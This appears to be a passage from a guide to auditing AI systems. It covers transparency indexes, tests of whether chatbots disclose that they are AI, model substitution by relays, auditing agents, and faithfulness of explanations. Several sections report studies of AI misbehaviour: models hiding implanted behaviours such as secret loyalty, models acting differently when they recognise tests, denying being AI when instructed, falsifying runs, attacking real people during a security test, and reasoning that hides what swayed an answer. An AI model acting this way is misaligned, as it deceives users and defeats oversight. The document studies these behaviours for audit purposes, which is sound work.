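The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but the two averages are not directly comparable because most of the indicators changed. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) reused the first edition's 100 indicators. For 2025, the researchers kept only nine of these unchanged, wrote 55 new ones, and derived the other 36 by modifying, splitting or merging old ones. Wan and colleagues describe the lower average as a decline in transparency.

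Many of the changes made points harder to get. In 2024 a company could earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, even an incomplete one. In 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model to have. A company that published the same information in both years could therefore have scored lower in 2025.

The set of companies also changed, which accounts for much of the drop. The nine companies in both editions fell by only about six points on average, from 55 in 2024 to 49 in 2025, while the four newcomers averaged less than 22. Scores among the nine changed very differently, with IBM gaining 31 points and Mistral losing 37.

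According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), participation also fell, with 30% of the companies contacted agreeing to submit reports, down from 74% the year before. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025, which probably lowered their scores, although Anthropic replied at length to its draft.

The fairest comparison would be the nine companies' total on the nine unchanged indicators, but Wan and colleagues instead give examples of companies that disclosed less than before. In 2024, AI21 Labs reported training on 1.2 trillion tokens (the units of text that a model processes), and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power. Neither company disclosed this information in 2025. Meta had reported using 16,000 chips of a named type, but a year later it gave the type and total hours of use without the number of chips.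 Stricter rules can't explain these cases, so some companies did become less open, though the size of the overall decline is unknown.

### Using an AI agent to gather the evidence

Researchers who compile a company's report themselves can easily overlook information the company has disclosed. In a 2023 critique, *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, the non-profit research group EleutherAI criticized the scorers of the index's first edition for marking BLOOM-Z, an openly released model, as not disclosing who owned the computers that trained it, although the answer was in a paper that the model's documentation linked to. The critique's writers had worked on BLOOM-Z or belonged to institutions that had, and their own scoring gave it 85%. An auditor should decide in advance which documents count and how many links to follow, because otherwise a low score might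 reflect only a short search.

In 2025, Wan and colleagues tested whether an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4 could help. They had it examine the six companies that had not written reports. For each indicator, the agent could run up to ten searches of the company's own websites and related pages, and read any PDFs it found. The researchers also searched independently, then compared the results.

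On average, the agent missed information that the researchers had found for 8 indicators per company, and found additional information for 13. It did worst on resources, where the evidence tends to be deep in a few technical documents. It did best on the model's use, where it found extra material scattered across policy pages and announcements for almost 9 indicators per company. For Anthropic, whose model the agent was running on, it missed information for 9 indicators and found extra information for 13, close to the average.

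These figures compare two imperfect searches and don't account for anything both missed. The agent also returned material that looked relevant but wasn't, and recognising this often took expert knowledge. People made all the final decisions, so the test supports using agents to search more than it supports letting them score. Current models would probably search better than Claude 4 did. An auditor could have an agent collect candidate passages, require a link for each, and leave the scoring to two people.

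### Partnership on AI's review and newer indexes

Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, reviewed 13 model providers in 2026 without giving them numerical scores. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) draws on more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports, and concerns only what providers publish about a model's effects once people are using it. It rates progress separately for the leading providers and the rest:

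| Practice | Leaders | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information about usage | Significant | Limited or moderate |
| Enabling and sharing research on effects on society | Moderate | Moderate |
| Reporting incidents and policy violations | Moderate | Limited |
| Sharing user feedback | Moderate | Moderate |

The first rating for the others is uncertain because the summary gives "limited" in one place and "moderate" in another.

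Separating the leaders from the rest is useful because a few open companies can raise the average even if the others change nothing. However, ratings such as "moderate" are harder to check than a yes-or-no indicator with a published reason. The ratings also measure progress, so a provider that at first disclosed very little could show more progress than one that was already open.

The two reviews broadly agree. In the Index, companies earned 25% of the points for usage data and 29% for information about the model's impact. Partnership on AI found that the public can now learn more than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but cannot learn how often harms and serious incidents occur. It also warns that, under recent laws and voluntary commitments, companies increasingly disclose information privately. An index based on public documents would not include what regulators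 learn this way.

No 2026 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index appears to have come out by early December 2026. Wan and colleagues based the 2025 edition's questions about data on the categories in the EU's template for training-data summaries. If the legal duty to publish those summaries is working, scores on these questions should rise in the next edition.

Some newer indexes measure other things. The Future of Life Institute published its latest AI Safety Index in July 2026. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that seven experts graded nine companies, and that Anthropic came first in five of six areas. The grades cover safety practices as well as disclosure, so they can't replace a transparency score.

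*MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests of language models for the German public sector, scores 39 models on 21 questions based on the EU AI Act's documentation requirements. The average score was 64%. Apertus 70B, which the Swiss AI project designed with the Act in mind, scored highest at 90%. OpenAI's two downloadable models each scored 74%, while the company's o3 earned 35 points in the Index. The models and questions differed, and *MÖVE* allows up to two points per question, so percentages from different indexes are hard to compare.

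### Are equal weights arbitrary?

Because every indicator is worth one point, the weight of a topic depends on how many indicators the researchers chose to include on it. In the 2025 Index, twelve indicators concern how the developer acquired its data, while only three come under accountability: oversight before release, protection for whistleblowers, and commitments to governments. A company that disclosed nothing on those three could still score 97 out of 100.

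EleutherAI made a similar objection to the first edition, arguing that the Index measured how well a company documents a commercial product. By its count, releasing a model's weights and training data earned 3 points out of 100, though many researchers consider these the most important kinds of transparency. GPT-4 scored 48, even though OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing about how it built the model. Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote EleutherAI's critique, later reviewed the 2025 indicators.

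Wan and colleagues also report each company's 2025 average across the 15 largest topics, counting every topic equally however many indicators it has. This provides a partial check on how much the weights matter. Amazon overtakes Google, Meta overtakes DeepSeek, and xAI moves just ahead of Midjourney, but no company moves more than one place, so the broad ranking is fairly robust to this change.

The ranking for a single topic can differ considerably from the overall ranking. DeepSeek scored 44% on computing power and Anthropic 0%, but on risks Anthropic scored 60% and DeepSeek 20%. An auditor should therefore pick the indicators that match the audit's criteria before looking at any scores, and report those results separately. For the benefits office, most of the 100 indicators would be irrelevant, and the auditor would have to add some about what claimants can find out.

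Small differences in the total also deserve little attention. The scorers initially disagreed on an average of between ten and eleven indicators per company, and another team might have settled a few of them differently. That could easily reverse the order of Google, which scored 41, and Amazon, which scored 39. EleutherAI suggested using such disagreements to put error bars on the scores, which would discourage people from overinterpreting a two-point gap.

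### Does the Index reward effort?

The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the other six averaged 25. Part of the gap must come from the reports, because companies used them to disclose things that nobody could have found by searching, such as how their teams are organised. But companies willing to write a report may also be more open to begin with.

Wan and colleagues try to separate these explanations with six indicators that depend on something public, such as downloadable weights or terms of use. A company can't create these by writing a report, and the researchers could find them without one. Companies with their own reports averaged 4.6 of the six points, and the others averaged 3.5. The reporting companies seem more open, but the difference is much smaller than for the Index as a whole, which suggests that a good deal of the overall gap comes from the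 reports themselves. Six indicators and 13 companies are too few for a firm estimate.

Rewarding effort may not be a fault. The information in the reports becomes public, and in 2024 companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. IBM now advertises its first place in the Index in IBM Research's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI*, where it also announces that it has published the details of its Granite 4.0 models and their data in machine-readable form. Such disclosure is probably good for users, whatever the motive.

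Companies may write their disclosures for the scorers instead of for users. EleutherAI called the first edition of the Index a mostly "pay-to-win game" in which a company could hire staff to write something about every item, an advantage that small research groups lack. The 2025 Index made this harder by requiring specific facts, but it also gave companies example answers, and almost all of IBM's answers follow the format of the example. Auditors can handle this fairly by reporting two scores, one for what they found before contacting the company and one updated after its reply. The first shows what an ordinary user could have learned, and the difference between them shows what the company was willing to add when asked.

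### What a point is worth

A company earns a point by giving an answer of the required kind, which can be an admission that it does not know. It can earn the point on the treatment of data workers by stating that it does not know how they are treated, and the point on energy use by explaining what information it lacks and why. Writer earned every point for usage data, although no company published detailed statistics on how much people use its model. Writer probably earned them by explaining that it does not get this information from the businesses that deploy its model.

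When a developer admits that it does not know something, the auditor learns whom to ask next. But if such admissions earn points, the total score would be misleading as a measure of what the public knows. An auditor can avoid this by recording "does not know" as a separate result.

The scorers also chose to rely on official sources, so they had no independent check on the companies' answers, such as IBM's figure of $10 million or OpenAI's statement that website owners can block its crawler. A company that invented plausible numbers could in principle score 100. Any review of documents has this limit, and checking whether the answers are true requires testing the system.

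Accurate answers can also mislead if the company chose which ones to give. *Evaluation Cards* recommends that developers disclose whether they tested earlier versions of a model and left out the results, and whether the version they tested is the one they released. If the benefits system's supplier tested five versions and published the error rate of the best one, but the office runs another, the published figure could be accurate without describing the office's system. An auditor can catch this by asking for a dated list of all tests, including unpublished ones, and comparing the version numbers with the one in the office's log.

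## Testing a system's behaviour against the developer's claims

Suppose the benefits office adds a chatbot, built on a developer's general-purpose assistant, to answer claimants' questions. The developer claims in its system card that the assistant discloses it is an AI in 95% of cases. To check this, an auditor states the claim as a measurable rate, confirms that the tested version is the one in use, draws questions that resemble real ones, runs the test and compares the result with the claim. Mistakes in the first three steps are the most dangerous because they don't make the final percentage look any less precise.

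### Stating the claim as a rate

An auditor can't interpret the 95% figure without knowing what counts as a case. In *RealityTest* (2026), a test of AI disclosure from the UK AI Security Institute, researchers showed 784 people from 49 countries the latest message in a conversation and asked what they would say next to find out whether they were talking to a person or an AI. Only 31% of the replies were direct questions. Another 18% were questions about the other party's life, such as whether they were married, and 11% were requests for a demonstration, such as a video call. In 37%, people made no explicit attempt to find out. An assistant could disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks directly and still leave most of these people unsure.

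The auditor also has to define disclosure. *RealityTest* counts only an unambiguous statement as disclosure, not an evasive reply. A developer that counted every reply except a claim to be human would get a higher figure from the same conversations. The auditor might measure how often the chatbot clearly states that it is an AI in its next reply after a claimant asks directly. If the developer used a different definition, the auditor can report the result under both.

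### Confirming which system answers

The model's name and version number are not enough to identify a system, because a deployer usually adds a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts, and this can greatly change the result. *RealityTest* varied the instructions given to the three text models and three speech models that most often disclosed that they were AI. With no role, the models disclosed this in 75–91% of conversations. With a role such as a bank's customer service agent, the range was 52–78%, and with an added instruction never to admit to being an AI, it was 3–27%. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, researchers told three commercial models to play a human and asked each of them five questions, such as "Are you a bot?", 20 times. The models did not disclose that they were AI in any of the 300 replies.

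If an office's system prompt instructs its chatbot to be "Sam from the claims team", a rate that the developer measured without a system prompt is weak evidence of how the chatbot behaves as Sam. The auditor should test the chatbot through the chat window that claimants use, or obtain the office's system prompt and test with that.

The model answering the prompts may also not be the one advertised. Some customers reach models through relays, intermediaries that pass requests to a developer's model and return the answers. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) cites measurements showing that deceptive claims about which model is answering are fairly common among unofficial services. A relay can replace the advertised model for all requests or only some. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes replacing it for a small share of requests as the hard case, since the provider saves money while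 most answers still come from the advertised model.

Tests for whether a provider has substituted another model generally compare the service's answers with those of a trusted copy of the claimed model. Honest providers' answers also differ from the trusted copy's, because providers choose their own system prompts and randomness settings, usually without documenting them. *AgentProv* (2026) reports that tests based on a model's text can falsely accuse honest providers for this reason. Its test instead compares which tools, such as a search engine, the model chooses to use, and it detected the substitution in all 630 pairs of models tested. Before accusing a provider, an auditor should still run the test on the trusted copy with several different system prompts to see how often it raises a false alarm.

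A provider that recognised an audit could send only the auditor's requests to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test designed to avoid recognition by using ordinary-looking questions and asking each one only once. In the benefits office, where the auditor has some cooperation, a simpler method is to compare the model version in the office's log with the one in the system card, and to check again on the last day of testing in case someone updated the model.

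### Drawing questions that resemble real use

Among the text models in *RealityTest*, the phrasing of a direct question accounted for more of the variation in disclosure (26%) than the choice of model did (18%). Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest overall disclosure rate, at 92%, but it disclosed less than half the time for a substantial minority of phrasings.

An auditor who makes up the questions, or has a language model write them, will probably miss some of those phrasings. The researchers measured how much the questions in a set differed from one another, and people's questions scored 0.85 while machine-written ones scored 0.53. The auditor could ask a few hundred claimants what they would type, or take questions from the chatbot's log. The log is better evidence of real use, but it contains personal data and leaves out anyone who gave up on the chatbot.

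The questions should also follow the kind of messages that would precede them in real use. When the researchers put up to 20 exchanges before the question, disclosure rose sharply in some conversations, fell sharply in others and stayed the same in the rest. Knowing which model was being tested was not enough to predict the effect. If claimants typically ask the question after several messages about a late payment, the test conversations should include those messages.

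### Running the test and comparing the result

The auditor puts 400 different questions to the chatbot in separate conversations and saves every reply. In 368 of them, or 92%, the chatbot discloses that it is an AI. The usual approximate 95% interval for a rate *p* measured in *n* conversations is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

which gives 0.92 ± 0.027, or about 89.3% to 94.7%. The whole interval is below 95%, so the test does not support the developer's claim. If the true rate were 95%, the chance of seeing 368 or fewer disclosures would be less than 1%.

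Other results would have led to other conclusions:

| Disclosures in 400 conversations | Rate | 95% interval | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 368 | 92% | 89.3% to 94.7% | Claim not supported |
| 374 | 93.5% | 91.1% to 95.9% | Test cannot settle it |
| 390 | 97.5% | 96.0% to 99.0% | Claim supported |

The middle row is the most open to abuse. A developer might truthfully say that 374 disclosures are consistent with its claim, but they are equally consistent with a rate of 92%. The auditor should report that the test was too small and, if the claim matters enough, plan a larger one from scratch.

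The calculation assumes the marking is correct. A language model can mark thousands of replies cheaply, and the one used in *RealityTest* agreed closely with people on a sample of 305. But small errors matter when the claim is about a few percentage points. If the marker missed 3% of disclosures, an assistant that disclosed 95% of the time would score about 92%. A person should therefore read all 32 apparent failures, which takes perhaps half an hour, and a sample of the passes.

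It also assumes that the 400 conversations are independent. *Disclosure By Design* (2026), an earlier disclosure test, combined 20 questions with 35 system prompts to make 700 cases per model. This is a sensible way to compare system prompts, but it covers only 20 phrasings. Suppose the auditor had asked 20 questions 20 times each. Replies to the same question tend to be similar, so a repeat adds less information than a new question. The standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of times each question appears and *ρ* is the correlation between replies to the same question. If *ρ* is only 0.1, the 400 conversations are equivalent to about 138 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 87.5% and 96.5%, so the same 368 disclosures would be compatible with the claim.

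The test with 400 different questions shows that the developer's figure does not hold for the office's chatbot. The figure could still be accurate for the assistant without the office's instructions. If so, the developer is at fault for publishing it without stating the conditions under which it holds, and the office is responsible for its instructions.

### Collecting evidence from outside

An auditor without the office's cooperation can still gather evidence in several ways. The cheapest is usually to send questions through a model's programming interface. *RealityTest* compared 17 text models in five languages and found disclosure rates from 8% to 92% when users asked directly. Rates differed greatly even between models from the same company, with 13% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 86% for its GPT-5.1. This method lets the auditor control every input, but it tests the model under the auditor's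 instructions instead of the deployer's.

Auditors can record the output of a system in use by scraping, which means using software to collect what a website shows its visitors. In 2021 The Markup, an American news organisation, collected Amazon's results for thousands of popular searches and found that the company often placed its own brands above competitors with better ratings. Scraping can breach a site's terms of use, and it collects only what the site would show an unknown visitor.

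Auditors can test a system that adapts to each person by creating simulated users. In 2021, The Wall Street Journal gave automated TikTok accounts particular interests and found that the app could infer them largely from how long an account lingered on each video. Because auditors control how the accounts behave, they can easily trace any difference in what the accounts receive to its cause. However, simulated users may not behave like real ones, for example if they watch every sad video to the end.

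Data donated by real users avoids that problem, so Diakopoulos considers it stronger evidence than data from simulated users. But donors may differ from other users, and the data gets old. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026), who work at OpenAI, measured how much this matters. Few outsiders could do so, because the comparison requires a company's private records. They used WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose participants had agreed to share them in return for free use of a chatbot. They had five recent OpenAI models write a new final reply to each of about 100,000 of these conversations, counted 19 kinds of bad behaviour, and compared the rates with those in the company's own recent traffic.

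The predicted rates were wrong by a factor of 3.6 on average, or 4.0 when the marker could not see the models' private reasoning, as outsiders usually can't. That is accurate enough to tell rare behaviours from common ones, since their frequencies range from one in a hundred thousand to several in a hundred. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of behaviour most connected with AI agents, such as lying about tool use, than for the rest, presumably because WildChat consists mostly of short chats.

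An error of this size would be too large for testing the disclosure claim, because the 8% failure rate the auditor found is only 1.6 times the 5% the developer claims. The auditor could use old public conversations to show that a chatbot fails half the time, but would need recent questions from the office's claimants to settle a dispute over three percentage points.

### Forecasts that a developer can get wrong

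*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes a method for forecasting a model's failures. The developer takes recent real conversations with its current model, has the unreleased model write the next reply, and counts the failures. This gives auditors a better kind of claim to check, because the developer can compare the forecast with what happens after release.

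The researchers tested the method on OpenAI's models. In the 13 cases where a type of bad behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and a comparison was possible, the method predicted the direction of change correctly in 12. OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts chosen for their difficulty, were right in 7. When predicting the rates for GPT-5.4, the method did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Its worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model pointlessly uses web search to do arithmetic. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2.

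The strongest argument for forecasts is that the researchers could publish such a miss. A system card's claim that "our model rarely misleads users about its tools" is nearly impossible to refute, whereas a forecast of "1.7 per 100,000" can turn out to be wrong by a factor of 21. An auditor could ask to see the forecast before release, keep a dated copy and later check the developer's comparison with the observed rate. The developer would still be counting its own failures, so the auditor should grade a sample independently.

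### Test datasets and what they leave out

Auditors often use a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring method, because it saves work and lets them compare systems. Some benchmarks are linked to legal duties. Researchers at ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI released COMPL-AI in 2024. It translates the EU AI Act's broad principles into technical requirements and assigns existing benchmarks to them. *RealityTest* is narrower, and cites the duties in the EU AI Act and a Californian law to tell people when they are dealing with an AI.

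A mapping of this kind gives an auditor a starting point, but it is the researchers' interpretation of the law and does not bind a regulator or court. The tests also usually run on a model, while many legal duties concern a system in a particular setting. For example, a model could get full marks for disclosure and then deceive nearly everyone who asks after a deployer adds one sentence of instructions.

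Published benchmarks are also especially prone to overlap with a model's training data. The 1,956 written questions from *RealityTest* are free to download, while the 1,196 spoken ones are available only on request. A developer could train a model to respond well to the public questions without changing how it responds to others. The auditor can check for this by collecting new questions in the same way and comparing how often the model responds well to each set. A much lower rate on the new questions would suggest that the model has learned the public ones specifically. Ojewale and colleagues found that auditors struggled to obtain uncompromised data for such tests.

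Language coverage is another common weakness. In *RealityTest*, language accounted for only 1–3% of the variation in disclosure across English, Mandarin, Hindi, Spanish and French. Other behaviours may vary more between languages, and the test does not cover Turkish. The researchers also drew their scenarios from British participants and English-language discussions, then translated them by machine.

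### AI agents that audit other models

Since 2025, researchers have been testing whether AI agents can do some of an auditor's work, particularly searching for problems that nobody has thought to test for. An agent can hold hundreds of conversations with a model, follow up on odd answers and report possible problems.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well audits uncover hidden behaviour. They trained 56 models to have a hidden behaviour, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and not to disclose it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and then made ten guesses. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs when the agent used only ordinary conversation. Adding the best tool raised this to 58.0%. That tool used a second model to write many varied openings for the audited model to complete. Tools that read the model's internals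 did worse than the best conversational tools, unlike in some of Goyal and colleagues' experiments on access.

The success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had implanted the behaviour. For models that had learned it from documents describing it, the best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs, but it helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations. Nobody knows which kind a real hidden fault would resemble. All 56 models had an implanted behaviour, so these figures don't show how often the agent would report one in a model that had none. The agent was also allowed ten guesses, which is generous.

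*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) does report false alarms. Some developers let customers train a model further on their own data, and a malicious customer can use this to remove its safeguards. The agent had to tell malicious training from harmless training:

| What the agent could use | Detected at a 1% false-alarm rate | Detected at a 5% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
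| Questions to the model | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| The training data | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| All tools | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Even a false-alarm rate of 1% produces mostly false alarms when nearly all customers are honest. If 100 of every 100,000 training jobs were malicious, the agent with all its tools would catch about 56 of them and wrongly flag about 1,000 harmless ones, so only one alarm in 19 would be real. People could use the alarms to choose which jobs to investigate, but an alarm alone wouldn't establish that a job was malicious.

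*AgentDecept* (2026) tested a detector that looks for signs of falsification in a model's activations. Without access to Gemini itself, it replayed the records of Gemini-based agents through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and read that model's activations instead. The detector's AUROC was 0.979, close to the maximum of 1, but it found only 56.8% of the falsified runs at a 2% false-alarm rate and 18.9% at 1%. Auditors who buy or use such detectors should ask for the detection rate at a false-alarm rate they can tolerate, because a detector with a high AUROC can still miss most falsified runs at that rate.

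### When a system recognises a test

AI systems may behave differently when they recognise a test, in which case the rate of a behaviour measured in testing will not match the rate in use. Recognition is now common. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a briefing from the policy institute IAPS, the UK AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but mentioned this in only 2.3% of interactions. An auditor who searched the transcripts for remarks about testing would have missed most cases. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports similar findings for Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

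Anthropic reported that awareness of being tested seemed to shape a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for the newer Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. It based this on readings of the model's internals. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed, or even whether it got better or worse, so readers can't tell whether to adjust the safety results up or down.

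A system may behave better or worse in tests than in real use. In a small and tentative experiment, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a situation designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment measured agents' behaviour. For its predecessor, the same line made almost no difference (57% and 53%). Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found instead that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use.

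Hsu and Arnesen offer an explanation that may reconcile these results. Telling a model only that it was being tested had no significant effect on its score, but telling it the test's true purpose and telling it a false one moved the score substantially in opposite directions. A model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence, for example, might ignore a warning it would otherwise follow. The line in peralice's experiment gave a fairly good hint of what the test was about, so the improvement there would be consistent with this explanation. The evidence is still a correlation plus one intervention, but it suggests that auditors should examine what a model infers about a test's purpose as well as whether it recognises that it is being tested.

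Auditors can make a test harder for a model to recognise by using real conversations. Williams and colleagues found that models receiving replayed conversations showed signs of recognising a test about as often as in ordinary use, and far less often than in traditional tests. For the benefits chatbot, the auditor could place the question about AI inside a realistic exchange about a late payment. The auditor could also add a line revealing the test's purpose to part of the sample. If the disclosure rate rises from 92% to 99% with that line, the developer's 95% may have come from a test that the assistant recognised.

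Bad behaviour in a test matters even if the system suspects that it is being tested. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Similarly, if a benefits chatbot tells an auditor that it is human, the auditor should count a failure even if the log shows that it suspected a test, because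 it could have the same suspicion about a real claimant.

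## Testing whether users understand what they are told

A letter can contain all four statements that the auditor's criterion requires and still leave the claimant unable to do anything about a stopped payment. It may give a reason that had nothing to do with the flag, or give the real reason in words the claimant can't follow. An auditor therefore needs separate evidence on whether the office gave an explanation, whether the explanation accurately describes how the system reached its output, and whether the claimant can use it, for example to contest the decision.

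Payment records and copies of letters can show that the office gave an explanation. Some rules, such as New York City's on notices to job applicants, require little more than that. The auditor has to experiment on the system to find out whether an explanation is true, and test the explanation on people to find out whether they can use it.

### What EU law requires

Four provisions matter most, and they have different audiences:

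| Provision | Who should learn what | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | The deployer of a high-risk system gets instructions and enough information to interpret its output | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| AI Act, Article 50 | People learn that they are dealing with an AI system, or that content is artificial | 2 August 2026, with one exception |
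| AI Act, Article 86 | A person significantly affected by a decision based on an Annex III system can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Unclear |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 15(1)(h) | A person subject to an automated decision can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved | 2018 |

The exception to Article 50 concerns systems that generate synthetic text, images, sound or video. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, providers that had such systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the duties in Article 50(2), which include marking the output as artificial.

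It is less clear when Article 86 starts to apply. The 2026 amendment postponed the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*), but Article 86 is in a different chapter. Duties that the amendment does not address keep their original dates (Steptoe, *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*). This suggests that Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, and the classification rules are among the postponed sections. An auditor should take legal advice before reporting a breach of Article 86 that occurred before December 2027.

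The GDPR right is already usable, and a 2025 ruling made it more specific. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her credit standing insufficient. She asked how the assessment worked. In case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision. Dun & Bradstreet must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result may be enough, but giving her a complex formula is not. If the company claims trade secrecy, it must show the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much she may see.

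A deployer may still have this duty even if an employee makes the final decision. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects about automated decisions* links the ruling to a 2023 judgment on the credit agency SCHUFA, in which the Court treated a credit score as an automated decision if the business receiving it "draws strongly" on it. If caseworkers at the benefits office nearly always stop a payment when the system flags a claim, the flag could likewise count as an automated decision.

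### Checking whether an explanation is true

An explanation is faithful if it gives the factors that influenced the output. In *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways an explanation can be unfaithful. It can be incomplete, leaving out a factor that influenced the output, or unsound, citing a factor that did not.

An auditor can test whether an explanation is unsound or incomplete by changing one factor at a time and running the system again. Suppose the office's letters give a recent change of address as the reason for a flag. The auditor takes a sample of flagged claims, replaces the new address with the old one, and resubmits them. If nearly all the flags remain, the explanation may be unsound. The auditor then restores the new address and changes something the letters don't mention, such as nationality.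 If flags disappear, the explanation is incomplete.

The letter may still be right if the flag remains after the first change, because the claim might have two warning signs that are each enough for a flag. The auditor can check whether the score behind the flag changes, or remove both signs together. The altered claims also have to be plausible, because a system's response to an impossible combination of facts reveals little about how it treats real claims.

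Luo and colleagues reproduce an example from research by Matton and others. GPT-3.5 had to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job, and it chose the woman in 74% of trials. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70%. Its explanations usually credited the candidates' skills and often their ages, but never their gender.

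Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so an auditor has to compare rates rather than single answers. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected 30 responses to each version of a prompt. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain a short program containing a function that picks a random number, and it misstated the range of possible numbers in 26 of 30 responses. After the researchers renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had evidently caused it. An AI agent ran 5 to 15 such experiments for each odd behaviour it investigated, at about $1–2 per investigation.

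Karvonen and colleagues also gave an AI agent three tools that read a model's activations, and asked it to predict which changes to a prompt would matter. None of the tools improved the agent's predictions compared with reading the transcript alone. An auditor who can rerun the system should therefore do that rather than rely on a description of its internals.

### How often written reasoning mentions what swayed the answer

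Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people may take this text as an explanation of the answer. To test whether it does explain the answer, researchers usually ask a multiple-choice question, ask it again with a hint such as "a Stanford professor believes the answer is B", and keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer. They then count how often the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

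*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint and found 10,276 switched answers. Luo and colleagues ran a similar test on two small models. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) examined more realistic decisions, for example by varying a sentence about the applicant's religion in 2,500 synthetic loan applications.

| Study | Model | What swayed the answer | Swayed answers that acknowledged it |
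|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and others (2025), cited by Young | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Planted hints | 25% |
| Chen and others (2025), cited by Young | DeepSeek-R1 | Planted hints | 39% |
| Young | 12 models | Planted hints | 40% to 90%, 70% overall |
| Luo and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B | A user's stated preference | 22.5% |
| Luo and colleagues | Gemma-4-12B | A user's stated preference | 12% |
| Arcuschin and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | An applicant's religion | 12.4% |

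None of these tests covers the leading models of late 2026, and their results vary too widely to give a typical rate. Some of the variation comes from differences between the tests. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 75%, nearly twice the earlier one, probably because the hints were more explicit and the definition of acknowledgement was broader. The model may also have changed.

The method of grading matters just as much. Young's main grader, another language model, judged whether the reasoning presented the answer as dependent on the hint. A second method first searched for keywords and accepted any match, which raised the overall rate from 70% to 83%. For the professor's opinion, it raised the rate from 54% to 97%. A model that writes "the professor favours B, but let me check" has mentioned the hint without stating that the hint decided the answer. An auditor has to choose before grading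 whether a mention is enough, and a mention alone is of little use to someone who wants to contest a decision.

By a rough keyword count, the models also mentioned the hint in about 88% of their reasoning texts, compared with 29% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, though a short answer to a multiple-choice question may have little room for it. Either way, an auditor should test the text that users see. For many commercial systems, this is the answer and a summary of the reasoning, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic generally show instead of the full reasoning.

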